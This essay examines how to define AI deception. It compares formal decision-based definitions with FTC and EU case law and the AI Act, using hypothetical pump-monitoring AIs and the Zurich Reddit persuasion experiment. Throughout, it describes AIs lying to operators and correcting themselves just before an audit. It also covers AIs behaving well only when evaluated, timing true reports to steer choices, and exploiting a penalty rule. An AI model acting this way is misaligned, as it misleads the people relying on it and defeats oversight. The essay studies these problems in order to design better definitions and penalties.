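The false belief harmed the shopper when they set out, so a decision-based definition covers the deception only if the trip counts as a choice. Courts in the United States and the European Union have treated steps this small as choices.

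### The price of a stamp

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order businesses to stop deceptive practices, and federal appeals courts review its orders. The Second Circuit's *Exposition Press, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961) concerned a publisher whose authors normally paid most or all of their books' publishing costs. Its advertisement offered writers free brochures on how to publish a book and "get 40% royalties", without mentioning that the author paid. Fewer than one in ten of its authors made a profit.

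Writers who replied received brochures that explained the fee. In one example, an author would have to sell about 1,800 of 2,500 copies before the royalties covered the fee. The court accepted that the brochures cleared up the misunderstanding before anyone signed a contract. It still voted two to one to uphold the FTC's order barring the publisher from promising royalties unless it disclosed the fee alongside. The majority held that a seller breaks the law by securing the first contact through deception, even if the buyer learns the facts before agreeing to buy.

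Judge Friendly dissented. He thought a misled writer could lose at most a 4-cent stamp and some brief happiness, and might occasionally decide to publish with full knowledge of the facts. Of the four witnesses who had answered the advertisement, only one had thought there would be nothing to pay, and none was dissatisfied.

The majority replied that the FTC could infer that the advertisement had brought the publisher extra business. The laptop example shows how this can happen even when every buyer is fully informed. The majority also accepted that this injured competing publishers. Friendly answered that the FTC hadn't proved this injury, and that the FTC's own lawyer had told the court it wasn't relying on one.

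He also objected that the majority had taken its rule from a case with different facts. In *Carter Products* (1951), the correct information was on the package, but buyers didn't notice it until they had paid. In the pump example, the correction also comes after the costly act. Exposition Press's readers had also acted before they learned the truth, but they had only posted a letter.

In *Resort Car Rental System, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1975), the Ninth Circuit repeated the first-contact rule, that a deceptive first contact is unlawful even if the buyer is fully informed before signing. The companies rented out cars under the name "Dollar-A-Day", and the court upheld an order to drop it. The judges held that the public has no duty to check whether advertising is true, and that the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was deceived or harmed. But they also found that the companies'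 standard contracts tended to continue the deception, so these customers may never have received a correction as clear as the one in Exposition Press's brochures. The case is therefore weaker support for the rule than the opinion's wording suggests.

### When a false claim matters

Under the general test in the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if it is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct towards it. The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. This kind of injury is close to what Sobel calls damage.

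"Conduct" covers more than buying. The FTC brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affected what owners did with their cars rather than whether they bought them. The FTC (2016) restated the test in a later policy statement.

The FTC states the first-contact rule more cautiously than the courts did, writing that the law "may be violated" even if the customer later learns the truth. In one of its example cases, encyclopedia sellers misrepresented why they were contacting customers. Another example is the insincere offer used in bait and switch. The FTC describes this as advertising a product without really intending to sell it, in order to meet customers and steer them to a different product. In both examples, customers learned the truth before they bought anything.

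A correction can also come before anyone can act on the misleading claim. In a 1973 case about a contest, the FTC decided that the text of an advertisement had cured a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. Similarly, the pump's operator can't act on a lie that the AI withdraws before the operator reaches the switch.

The FTC also doesn't let a later benefit cancel an earlier deception. In a case against Sears, it rejected a money-back guarantee as a defence, since a refund doesn't compensate buyers for the time and expense of returning a large appliance. In *Spiegel, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1974), the Seventh Circuit discussed sellers who use a misrepresentation to overcome what they consider an irrational habit, such as a prejudice against reprocessed goods, and expect the buyer to be satisfied in the end. The court repeated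 that the law doesn't permit misrepresentation for this purpose. A regret measure that adds up gains and losses could classify the same seller as altruistic if the buyer was satisfied.

### Walking into the shop

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has a similar test. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to cause them to take a "transactional decision" they would not have taken otherwise. The directive defines this as any decision, including a decision not to act, about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to use a contractual right.

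In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), a case very like the laptop example, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered how early such a decision can come. An Italian supermarket promotion offered reductions of up to 50%, and its leaflet included a laptop at a special price. A customer went to the supermarket in Trento while the offer was still open and found the laptop wasn't available. The Italian competition authority fined the company that ran the supermarket and the one that had launched the promotion.

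On appeal, an Italian court asked the CJEU whether a false statement was enough by itself or also had to be likely to change a decision. The language versions of the directive differed on this. The CJEU answered that the statement must always be likely to change a decision. That could have helped the companies, because the customer knew the laptop was unavailable before deciding what, if anything, to buy instead.

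But the CJEU then ruled on what counts as a transactional decision, which the Italian court hadn't asked. It held that the term covers any decision directly related to the decision to purchase, in particular the decision to enter the shop. The judgment therefore required an effect on a decision but made that effect much easier to prove.

### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a test of this kind to AI systems and drops the connection with buying. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three things follow:

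- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision;
- as a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- that decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Running a faulty pump is a decision in the ordinary sense of the word, and a later correction wouldn't change what the operator had decided. Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, treat injuries and the destruction of property as significant, but not bruises or temporary discomfort. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while short-term, reversible effects may count for less unless they occur often. The prohibition could therefore cover a lie that wrecked the pump, but almost certainly not one that only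 wasted a stamp or a trip.

A correction could still help the AI's provider, but only by limiting the harm. If the AI admits the fault in time for the operator to stop the pump before it breaks, there may be no significant harm. However, the prohibition also covers harm that is only likely, so avoiding the harm may not be a defence.

The European Commission doesn't require anyone to have intended the deception, since a system may learn deceptive techniques because they improve its performance. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is under evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Like the AI that corrects its lie just before the audit, this system behaves well when someone is checking. The Commission considers this particularly dangerous because it defeats human oversight, but the prohibition still applies only if significant harm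 is reasonably likely.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and some of the conditions as highly subjective.

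The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For banned practices, the AI Office oversees systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants and high-risk AI*, and people can report suspected violations through a new complaints tool.

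William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two further prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so they don't concern deceiving the user. Regulators can also act under other laws. The European Commission used the Digital Services Act to open an investigation into X over its Grok tool in January 2026.

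### How small a decision can be

The American and European courts closed the loophole by counting more of the customer's actions as decisions, including ones taken before learning the truth, such as posting a letter or walking into a shop. They therefore didn't need to measure anyone's beliefs earlier.

It is hard to say which decisions should count. If entering a shop counts, clicking on a link might count too, and so might opening an email or reading to the end of a paragraph. Even continuing to listen is a choice, so almost any false belief could affect some choice. If all these choices counted, a decision-based definition would be as broad as one that counts every passing false belief. The FTC didn't go this far in the contest case. The headline may have persuaded people to read on, but the FTC didn't count reading on as an injury. The CJEU's limit is the phrase "directly related", but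 the court gives no further test for it in its judgment.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness* argues that people are reluctant to bring cases against manipulative website designs partly because they can't tell which designs the 2005 directive covers. If they lose, they may have to pay the other side's legal costs as well as their own.

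American law leaves much of the problem to the FTC's discretion. The majority in *Exposition Press* declined to decide whether the deception was too trivial to pursue, because it thought the FTC could better judge which of its many hundreds of complaints deserved attention. A developer who builds a definition of deception into training has nobody to make that judgement in each episode. The nearest substitute is a penalty proportional to the observer's loss, so that a lie that costs the observer only a stamp is barely penalized. The boundary of "decision" then matters less, but the developer has to put a value on each loss.

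### A typical person or a particular one

The formal definitions ask what one observer believed and did. The legal tests ask how a message is likely to affect a typical person.

| Test | Behaviour that must be likely to change | Whose behaviour | Further harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC statement | Any choice or conduct regarding a product | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the targeted group | None |
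| EU directive of 2005 | Any decision directly related to a purchase | The average consumer | None |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Any decision | An average member of the affected group, or sometimes a specific person | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

A regulator can therefore find deception where nobody was fooled, and can excuse a message that did fool someone. For example, the FTC says that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere may still sell it under that name. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, so a baker who deliberately exploited that belief would be in a weaker position.

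The outcome of a case can depend on how trusting the typical person is assumed to be. In 1961, the Second Circuit wanted the FTC to consider the least sophisticated readers. By 1983, the FTC was considering reasonable consumers, although misleading a significant minority of them was enough for a practice to count as deceptive. When the stakes are high, the AI's lie works on a trusting operator but not on a rational one who knows the AI's policy. An operator who has received a year of honest reports would presumably count as reasonable, even though trusting the AI is no longer justified under its policy.

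A regulator that asks about a typical person does not have to estimate what a particular customer believed, which proved very difficult in the dialogue experiments. This approach works well for an advertisement that thousands of people read, but less well when an AI adapts each message to one user, because a message that only one person receives has no average reader. The European Commission therefore lets authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

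A test based on typical people has an advantage in the low-stakes pump case. The CJEU compares the consumer's decision with the one they would have made without the misleading practice. The low-stakes operator would have run the pump even if the AI had said nothing, so the comparison would clear the AI if applied to that operator alone. But suppose the AI sends the same message to many plants, where a faulty pump does different amounts of damage. Without the message, every operator whose break-even chance of a fault is below 20% would stop the pump. If there are enough such operators, the false "safe" is likely to change a typical operator's decision, which makes it misleading even at a plant where it changed nothing. The FTC would probably reach the same result more quickly, because it presumes that explicit claims and safety claims are material unless the seller can show otherwise.

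## Cases where it is unclear whether the belief mattered to a choice

A museum's AI guide tells a visitor that a painting is an original, knowing that it is a copy, and admits the truth at the exit. The visitor had already paid and would have looked at the same pictures anyway, so they did nothing differently while they were misled.

This is not deception under the decision-based definitions. The visitor would have taken the same route if they had known about the copy, so there is no deception incentive under the 2022 test. Under the acceptance test, the visitor never believed the painting was an original, and their regret is zero. It is not deception under an end-of-episode test either, because the visitor's belief has been corrected by then. The lie counts as deception only under definitions based on the visitor's belief when the message arrives, such as Sobel's and Thormann's.

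An AI trained on rewards has no obvious reason to mislead someone whose response earns it nothing. If it keeps telling a lie that seems to affect nothing, the analyst has probably left a choice out of the model. For example, if the museum rewards the guide when visitors linger or leave a high rating, then lingering and rating are choices, and the lie may well have changed them. Adding these choices allows such a lie to count as deception under the definition, but it makes the list of choices longer, and a lie that changes nothing still doesn't count.

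### Two liars, either of whom is enough

Suppose two AIs monitor the high-stakes pump. Both know it is faulty but tell the operator it is safe, and the operator would have run it on either report alone. If one AI had kept quiet, the operator would still have lost 9.

Neither AI could have changed the choice alone, so neither meets the first condition of the 2022 test. Both lies also fail the 2023 definition's test for intention, because each AI would have earned just as much by being honest while the other lied. Regret against the prior correctly measures a loss of 9, but it doesn't show which AI caused it.

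Lawyers and philosophers know this problem well. The usual "but-for" test says that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first, and it fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a more flexible account of what caused a particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of it. In each version, an event caused an outcome if

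1. both of them happened,
2. the outcome would not have happened without the event, if we hold certain other facts fixed, and
3. no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The 2001 and 2005 versions let us hold other facts, within limits, at values they didn't actually have. If we suppose that the second AI was silent, the first AI's lie makes the difference between running the pump and stopping it. The same is true of the second AI's lie if we suppose that the first AI was silent, so each lie is a cause.

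Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold other facts fixed only at their actual values. Since the second AI did lie, removing only the first lie would not change the operator's choice. The two lies together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern's example is a forest fire started by an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, either of which would have burned the forest down alone. He suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense. For deception, we should therefore ask whether a lie was part of a cause of the operator's choice, and both AIs' lies were.

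The account also handles cases with a backup liar. Suppose the second AI's message reaches the operator only after they have started the pump. If the first AI had said nothing, the second message would have been enough to make the operator start it, so the first lie is not a cause under the but-for test. But the second message did not actually arrive in time, and we can hold that fact fixed. Without the first lie, the operator would then have heard nothing and stopped the pump. Under all three versions of the account, the first lie is therefore a cause and the second is harmless.

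An operator's prior belief can act as a backup in the same way. At low stakes, the operator would have run the pump without any message. If the AI could have said "faulty", its lie is still a cause under every version, because that message would have stopped the pump. If the AI could only say "safe" or stay silent, whether the lie is a cause depends on how we draw the causal graph. If the graph has one variable for the message and one for the choice, the lie does not cause the choice. If it has separate variables for "ran the pump because of the message" and "ran it because of the prior", we can hold the second at "no", and the lie becomes a cause.

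Halpern discusses a similar puzzle, in which an engineer switches a train to the right-hand track and the two tracks rejoin before the station. Whether the switch caused the train to arrive depends on which variables describe the tracks. He proposes giving less weight to abnormal situations, such as a train that takes neither track. An operator who hears nothing and then ignores their own prior is also abnormal, so this approach favours concluding that the lie caused nothing.

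This dependence on the modeller's choices is a drawback of the repair. Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that one definition of causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions. It describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account.

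### The question nobody asked

An AI tells a tenant that the deadline for a rent rebate is a week later than it really is, and gives the right date once the deadline has passed. A log of the tenant's actions during that week is empty, although the lie cost them the rebate.

A decision-based definition covers this case if the analyst lists "apply" as an option on each day before the deadline. The option of checking is easier to forget. Suppose the pump's operator can order an inspection that reveals the pump's condition but reduces the payoff by 0.3. At low stakes, running the pump based on the prior alone is worth 0.2, while inspecting it and running it only if it is safe is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An operator who has heard nothing from the AI therefore inspects. An operator who trusts the AI's statement that the pump is safe puts the chance of a fault at 1.3%, sees no point in inspecting,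 and runs the pump.

| Options in the model | Payoff from acting on the prior | Payoff after the lie | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or stop | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Run, stop or inspect | −0.3 | −3 | 2.7 |

When the operator has the option to inspect the pump, the lie leaves them 2.7 worse off, whereas without that option it looks as though they would have made the same mistake anyway. Including the option also improves the acceptance test, because an operator who still has a 20% doubt and inspects the pump no longer counts as believing that it is safe.

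An analyst who counts every check the observer might have made faces the same difficulty as the courts that widened the meaning of "decision", since almost any false belief discourages some question. An unasked question also leaves no record, so to find out whether an operator would have inspected the pump, an auditor would have to look at what similar operators do when nobody reassures them.

### The right choice for a false reason

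The pump has a leaking seal. The AI blames the motor, and the operator stops the pump, which they would also have done if they had known about the seal.

The 2022 test finds no difference between those two choices. Regret is −3 at low stakes, so the AI counts as altruistic. The 2023 definition reaches a similar answer in more steps. The operator counts as falsely believing that the motor is failing, because they would have run the pump if they had known the motor was fine. But if the AI only wanted the pump stopped, naming the seal would have worked just as well, so the lie fails the test for intention.

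Under Sobel's main definition, which is based on beliefs, the message is deceptive if the AI could have named the seal. Definitions based on payoff provide little basis for objecting to a lie that leads someone to the right choice, even though that person might object strongly.

The false reason usually matters at the next choice. An operator who blames the motor will order a new one. The operator loses nothing if the AI corrects itself before the order goes out, but otherwise pays for the wrong part. The best way to fix the definition is therefore to trace the belief to later choices that depend on the reason as well as the conclusion. This also partly answers the question that Abdulhai and colleagues left open about such cases, because which beliefs are relevant to the task depends on how many tasks we count. But somebody has to decide where to stop, since a wrong idea about motors could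 influence the operator's purchases for years.

### One person is misled and another acts

An AI tells the night operator that the pump is safe. The night operator writes this in the log and goes home. The day operator reads the log and runs the pump. The AI then tells the night operator the truth.

If we count only the night operator as an observer, we find hardly any effect of the lie. They never touched the pump, they lost nothing, and they now know about the fault. The obvious fix is to count anyone who acts on the message as an observer. The day operator ran the pump believing it was safe, the AI didn't believe this, and the AI lied to get the pump running. By the 2023 definition, the AI deceived the day operator without ever speaking to them. The night operator also made a choice when they wrote the log entry, and they would have written something else if they had known about the fault.

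A correction has to reach everyone who might act on the lie, which is hard once the message starts to spread.

The definitions still miss people who were harmed but never misled, such as a neighbour whose cellar floods when the pump breaks, because regret counts only the observer's payoff. A designer can add other people's losses to the penalty, but the total then measures the damage done by a lie and no longer shows who was deceived.

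### True news, held back

An agent can also shape a choice without saying anything false. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a principal who privately watches events and chooses when to tell someone else about them. In the main example, a worker stops to check their email once they think it likely enough that a message has arrived. Their employer wants them to keep working and can make the computer beep when there is an email.

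Suppose emails arrive once an hour on average, at random, and the worker checks when the chance that one is waiting rises above 50%. The formulas in Ely's appendix then give these averages:

| Employer's rule | Average time before the worker stops |
|---|---|
| Never beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after an email arrives | 102 minutes |

People work longer with an immediate beep than with no beep, because silence then means that the inbox is empty. They work even longer with the delayed beep. From the 42nd minute on, silence means only that no email had arrived 42 minutes earlier. The chance that one has arrived since is exactly 50%, just low enough to keep them working. Ely proves that the employer can't improve on this rule.

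The definitions differ on whether the employer deceives the worker. By the acceptance test, the worker believes that the inbox is empty, and they are wrong for 42 minutes after an email arrives. The employer knows this and delays the beep to keep them working, so this is deception under the 2023 definition. The 2022 test doesn't strictly apply, because the employer has committed to a rule that isn't a best response. Once a beep is due, the employer would gain by suppressing it.

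To calculate regret, suppose the worker gains 1 for each hour they work with an empty inbox and loses 1 for each hour they work while an email waits. On their prior alone, they would stop after 42 minutes. The delayed beep leaves them worse off than stopping then would whenever the email arrives within the first 84 minutes, which happens on three days out of four. On the other days it leaves them better off, and the average difference is exactly zero.

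A worker who knows the rule doesn't seem to be deceived. They correctly think there is a 50% chance of an email, and nobody has told them that the inbox is empty. If a colleague's employer uses the same delay but says that the beep is immediate, the colleague is certain that the inbox is empty and is often wrong. Both work until they hear the beep, so the two cases are the same under any definition based only on what they did.

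A chance to check the inbox would distinguish the two workers, because the informed one would give up a few seconds to look and the misled one would see no reason to. Another fix is to require that the observer be wrong about the agent's policy. This has a serious drawback, because it would clear any agent whose lying is common knowledge. The weak agent in the war game would no longer count as deceptive, and neither would an AI that always says "safe" to an operator who knows that it always does.

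In *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion*, Gundogan and Bastopcu (2025) study a sender who always tells the truth but can report good news more often than bad. They point out that market rules forbid misrepresentation but sometimes allow a firm to delay true news. In their model, the receiver either acts on the latest message or ignores the sender.

Suppose a pump runs for a day on average before it breaks and takes a day on average to repair, so it is faulty half the time. With no information, the low-stakes operator keeps it stopped. The AI can send a limited number of reports. Its best policy is to report bad news just often enough that the operator keeps listening, which here means twice a day while the pump is faulty, and to use the rest of its reports for good news. If it sends six reports a day while the pump is sound, the operator's time divides as follows.

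| | Pump is sound | Pump is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator runs it | 45% | 15% |
| Operator stops it | 5% | 35% |

The pump runs 60% of the time but is sound only 50% of the time. Every report was true when the AI sent it. The operator's average payoff is 0.45 − 3 × 0.15 = 0, the same as if they had ignored the reports. If they could always see the pump's condition, they would earn 0.5.

Regret against the prior is zero on average in both models because an agent that times its news as well as it can gives the observer just enough benefit to keep them listening and takes the rest for itself. Detecting this kind of timing requires a different baseline, such as what the observer would have done if the agent had reported promptly.

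The result depends on the operator being unable to learn from silence. In this example, "sound" reports come quickly, so an operator who knew the schedule would get suspicious when they stopped. About five hours after the last one, the chance of a fault would pass 25% and the operator would stop the pump.

Sometimes a promise to reveal the truth later changes the choice. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020), an agent wants a decision-maker to wait, and its best strategy is to commit to revealing everything after a delay. If it can't commit, the promise is credible only when the agent's bias is small. A developer who saw a full and honest report at the end might take it as evidence of good conduct, even though the agent had used the promise of that report to delay the decision.

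Observers can judge a delay in reporting only if they know how old the news is. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) considers a sender who can't prove when its evidence arrived, when bad conditions can improve. A receiver who hears bad news has to average over the dates when the sender might have gotten it. The paper finds an equilibrium in which the sender discloses good evidence at once and bad evidence late, in isolated bursts. If an AI monitors equipment, the plant can easily address this problem by logging when the AI receives each sensor reading. An auditor can then see how long the AI waited to report a fault, though not whether it had a good reason to wait, such as confirming the reading.

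### Beliefs that outlast the correction

In the cases so far, a correction has always worked, but a false belief can keep its influence after it is corrected. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. Psychologists call this "belief perseverance", and they call the similar effect of corrected misinformation "continued influence".

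An auditor would have found many false beliefs by asking those participants how good they were at the task, but none by asking whether their scores were real. An end-of-episode test can therefore catch a lasting effect only if it covers the conclusions people drew from the lie as well as the lie itself.

In the pump example, suppose the AI backs up its lie by saying that the pump's vibration is normal. After the correction, the operator knows that this pump is faulty, but a week later they ignore the same vibration in another pump. A decision-based definition can count the second mistake if the episode is long enough to include it. The 2023 definition probably wouldn't, even though the lie caused a real loss, because the AI lied to get the first pump running and had no interest in the second.

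Researchers can measure the lasting effects of a corrected lie by comparing people who heard the lie and the correction with people who heard neither. This works for an experiment or a product with many users, but it can't establish how the lie affected one operator. Lasting effects help explain why psychology's ethics code treats an experiment as deceptive even when the researchers explain everything afterwards.

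### The AI comments on r/changemyview

People post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, to invite others to argue against their opinions. They award a point, called a delta, to a comment that changes their view. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

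The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and another an employee of a domestic violence shelter. For some replies, a second language model first guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

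Ho (2025) reported that the researchers eventually told the forum's moderators, in what they called "part of a disclosure step". The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million users. Anyone who read the announcement then had a true belief about who had written the comments, but they had already replied and awarded their deltas.

Readers had two kinds of false belief, which affected different choices. The first was that a person had written the comment. Some people would not have spent an evening arguing with a chatbot, and replying was a choice even if it took only time. The second was that the writer had lived through what they described, which matters most for the deltas. A reader persuaded by a logical argument might have awarded the delta anyway, because the argument is equally good whoever wrote it. But a story about what happens in a shelter is evidence only if the writer worked there.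 A reader who changed their mind because of such a story gave the delta for something that never happened, and learning that an AI wrote it doesn't automatically undo the change of mind.

The clearest case may be the moderators, who did nothing. The forum bans AI-generated comments, so the moderators could have removed these if they had known about them. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who asked in advance, but could not accept the manipulation of members. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit also didn't know about the experiment until it was over. Users never got to decide whether to take part.

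Intention is unusually easy to establish for the first false belief. The researchers said they did not disclose the use of AI because doing so "would have rendered the study unfeasible". In other words, they hid it because readers would have responded differently, which is the kind of intention the 2023 definition requires. Intention is less clear for the invented biographies, because language models wrote the comments and the researchers say they reviewed each one only for harm.

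A definition based on lost payoff is much harder to apply, because people disagree about what anyone lost. The university called the risks minimal, although it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and said it had caused harm. A user who dropped a bad opinion after reading a good argument could have negative regret, and the definition would then classify the bots as altruistic.

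Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, worried about whether people on the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Someone who now suspects a real survivor of being a chatbot has gained a new false belief from the correction. The researchers presumably didn't intend this either, but it will affect how people treat each other on the forum long after everyone knows the truth about the study.

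### Lies that change no choice

Many people must have read one of the invented stories, believed it, and closed the page. If none of their choices depended on the story, a decision-based definition implies that nobody deceived them, which is hard to accept.

The opposing view is that a false belief can wrong someone by itself. Most of the philosophical tradition supports this view, since, as Sobel notes, none of the standard definitions of deceiving refers directly to consequences. It also fits how people react. Someone who learns that a friend has been lying to them for years doesn't work out which decisions would have gone differently before feeling wronged. Even if none would have, the friend has treated their understanding of their own life as something to manage. The human ratings that favoured combining belief and payoff also support this view.

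A defender of decision-based definitions could reply that people value true beliefs, so a false one is already a loss. Abdulhai and colleagues take this approach when they argue that regret can cover white lies if the designer chooses the listener's reward carefully. But a reward for accurate beliefs brings back the need to measure beliefs, which decision-based definitions were meant to avoid. The opposing view seems right about what the word "deceive" means. That doesn't mean a developer should penalise every false belief equally, because an agent penalised for any momentary misunderstanding may do best by saying very little.

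One compromise is to count a case if the observer has a false belief at the end or if a false belief affected a choice along the way. This rule covers both the AI that corrects its lie after the pump has run and the reader who still believes an invented story. In training, it also gives an agent that has already lied a reason to correct itself, which a penalty for the first choice alone would not. However, the developer needs both a record of choices and an estimate of final beliefs, which is noisy. The rule also still misses the museum guide, who corrected a lie that had affected nothing.

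The other rule counts choices the observer *might* have faced while they were misled. Suppose two AIs tell the same lie about a high-stakes pump to different operators, and one operator happens to be at lunch until the correction arrives. It seems wrong to clear that operator's AI just because the operator was away, and under this possible-choice rule both lies count as deception.

Without limits, this rule collapses into one that counts every false belief. The lie moves an operator's estimate of a fault from 20% to 1.3%, which would change the choice of anyone whose break-even point lies between those figures, and somebody's always might. The rule needs to weight each possible choice by how likely it was:

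penalty = Σ (chance of facing the choice while misled × loss from choosing wrongly)

If the AI withdraws its lie after five seconds, and the operator has a one in a thousand chance of reaching the switch in that time, the penalty at high stakes is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. If the lie stands all morning and there is an even chance that the operator starts the pump, the penalty is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The brief lie receives a smaller penalty because the operator is likely to make fewer choices while misled. The penalties for time spent misled, by contrast, did not depend on the stakes.

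| Case | Affected choice only | Combined rule | Possible-choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI corrects the lie after the pump has run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| AI corrects the lie while the operator is at lunch | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, by the chance that they had stayed |
| Reader goes on believing an invented story | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts, by the chance that a choice comes up |
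| AI withdraws "safe" after five seconds | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Barely counts |

The weak point of the possible-choice rule is that it relies on someone's estimate of the chances. If the designer assumes that the operator is equally likely to reach the switch at any minute of the hour, the AI's penalty for a one-minute lie is only 9 / 60 = 0.15. An AI that can see the operator walking towards the switch will lie in that minute and gain 1. The designer can prevent this by setting the penalty to the estimated or actual loss, whichever is larger, but then has to record what the operator did as well as forecast what they might have done.
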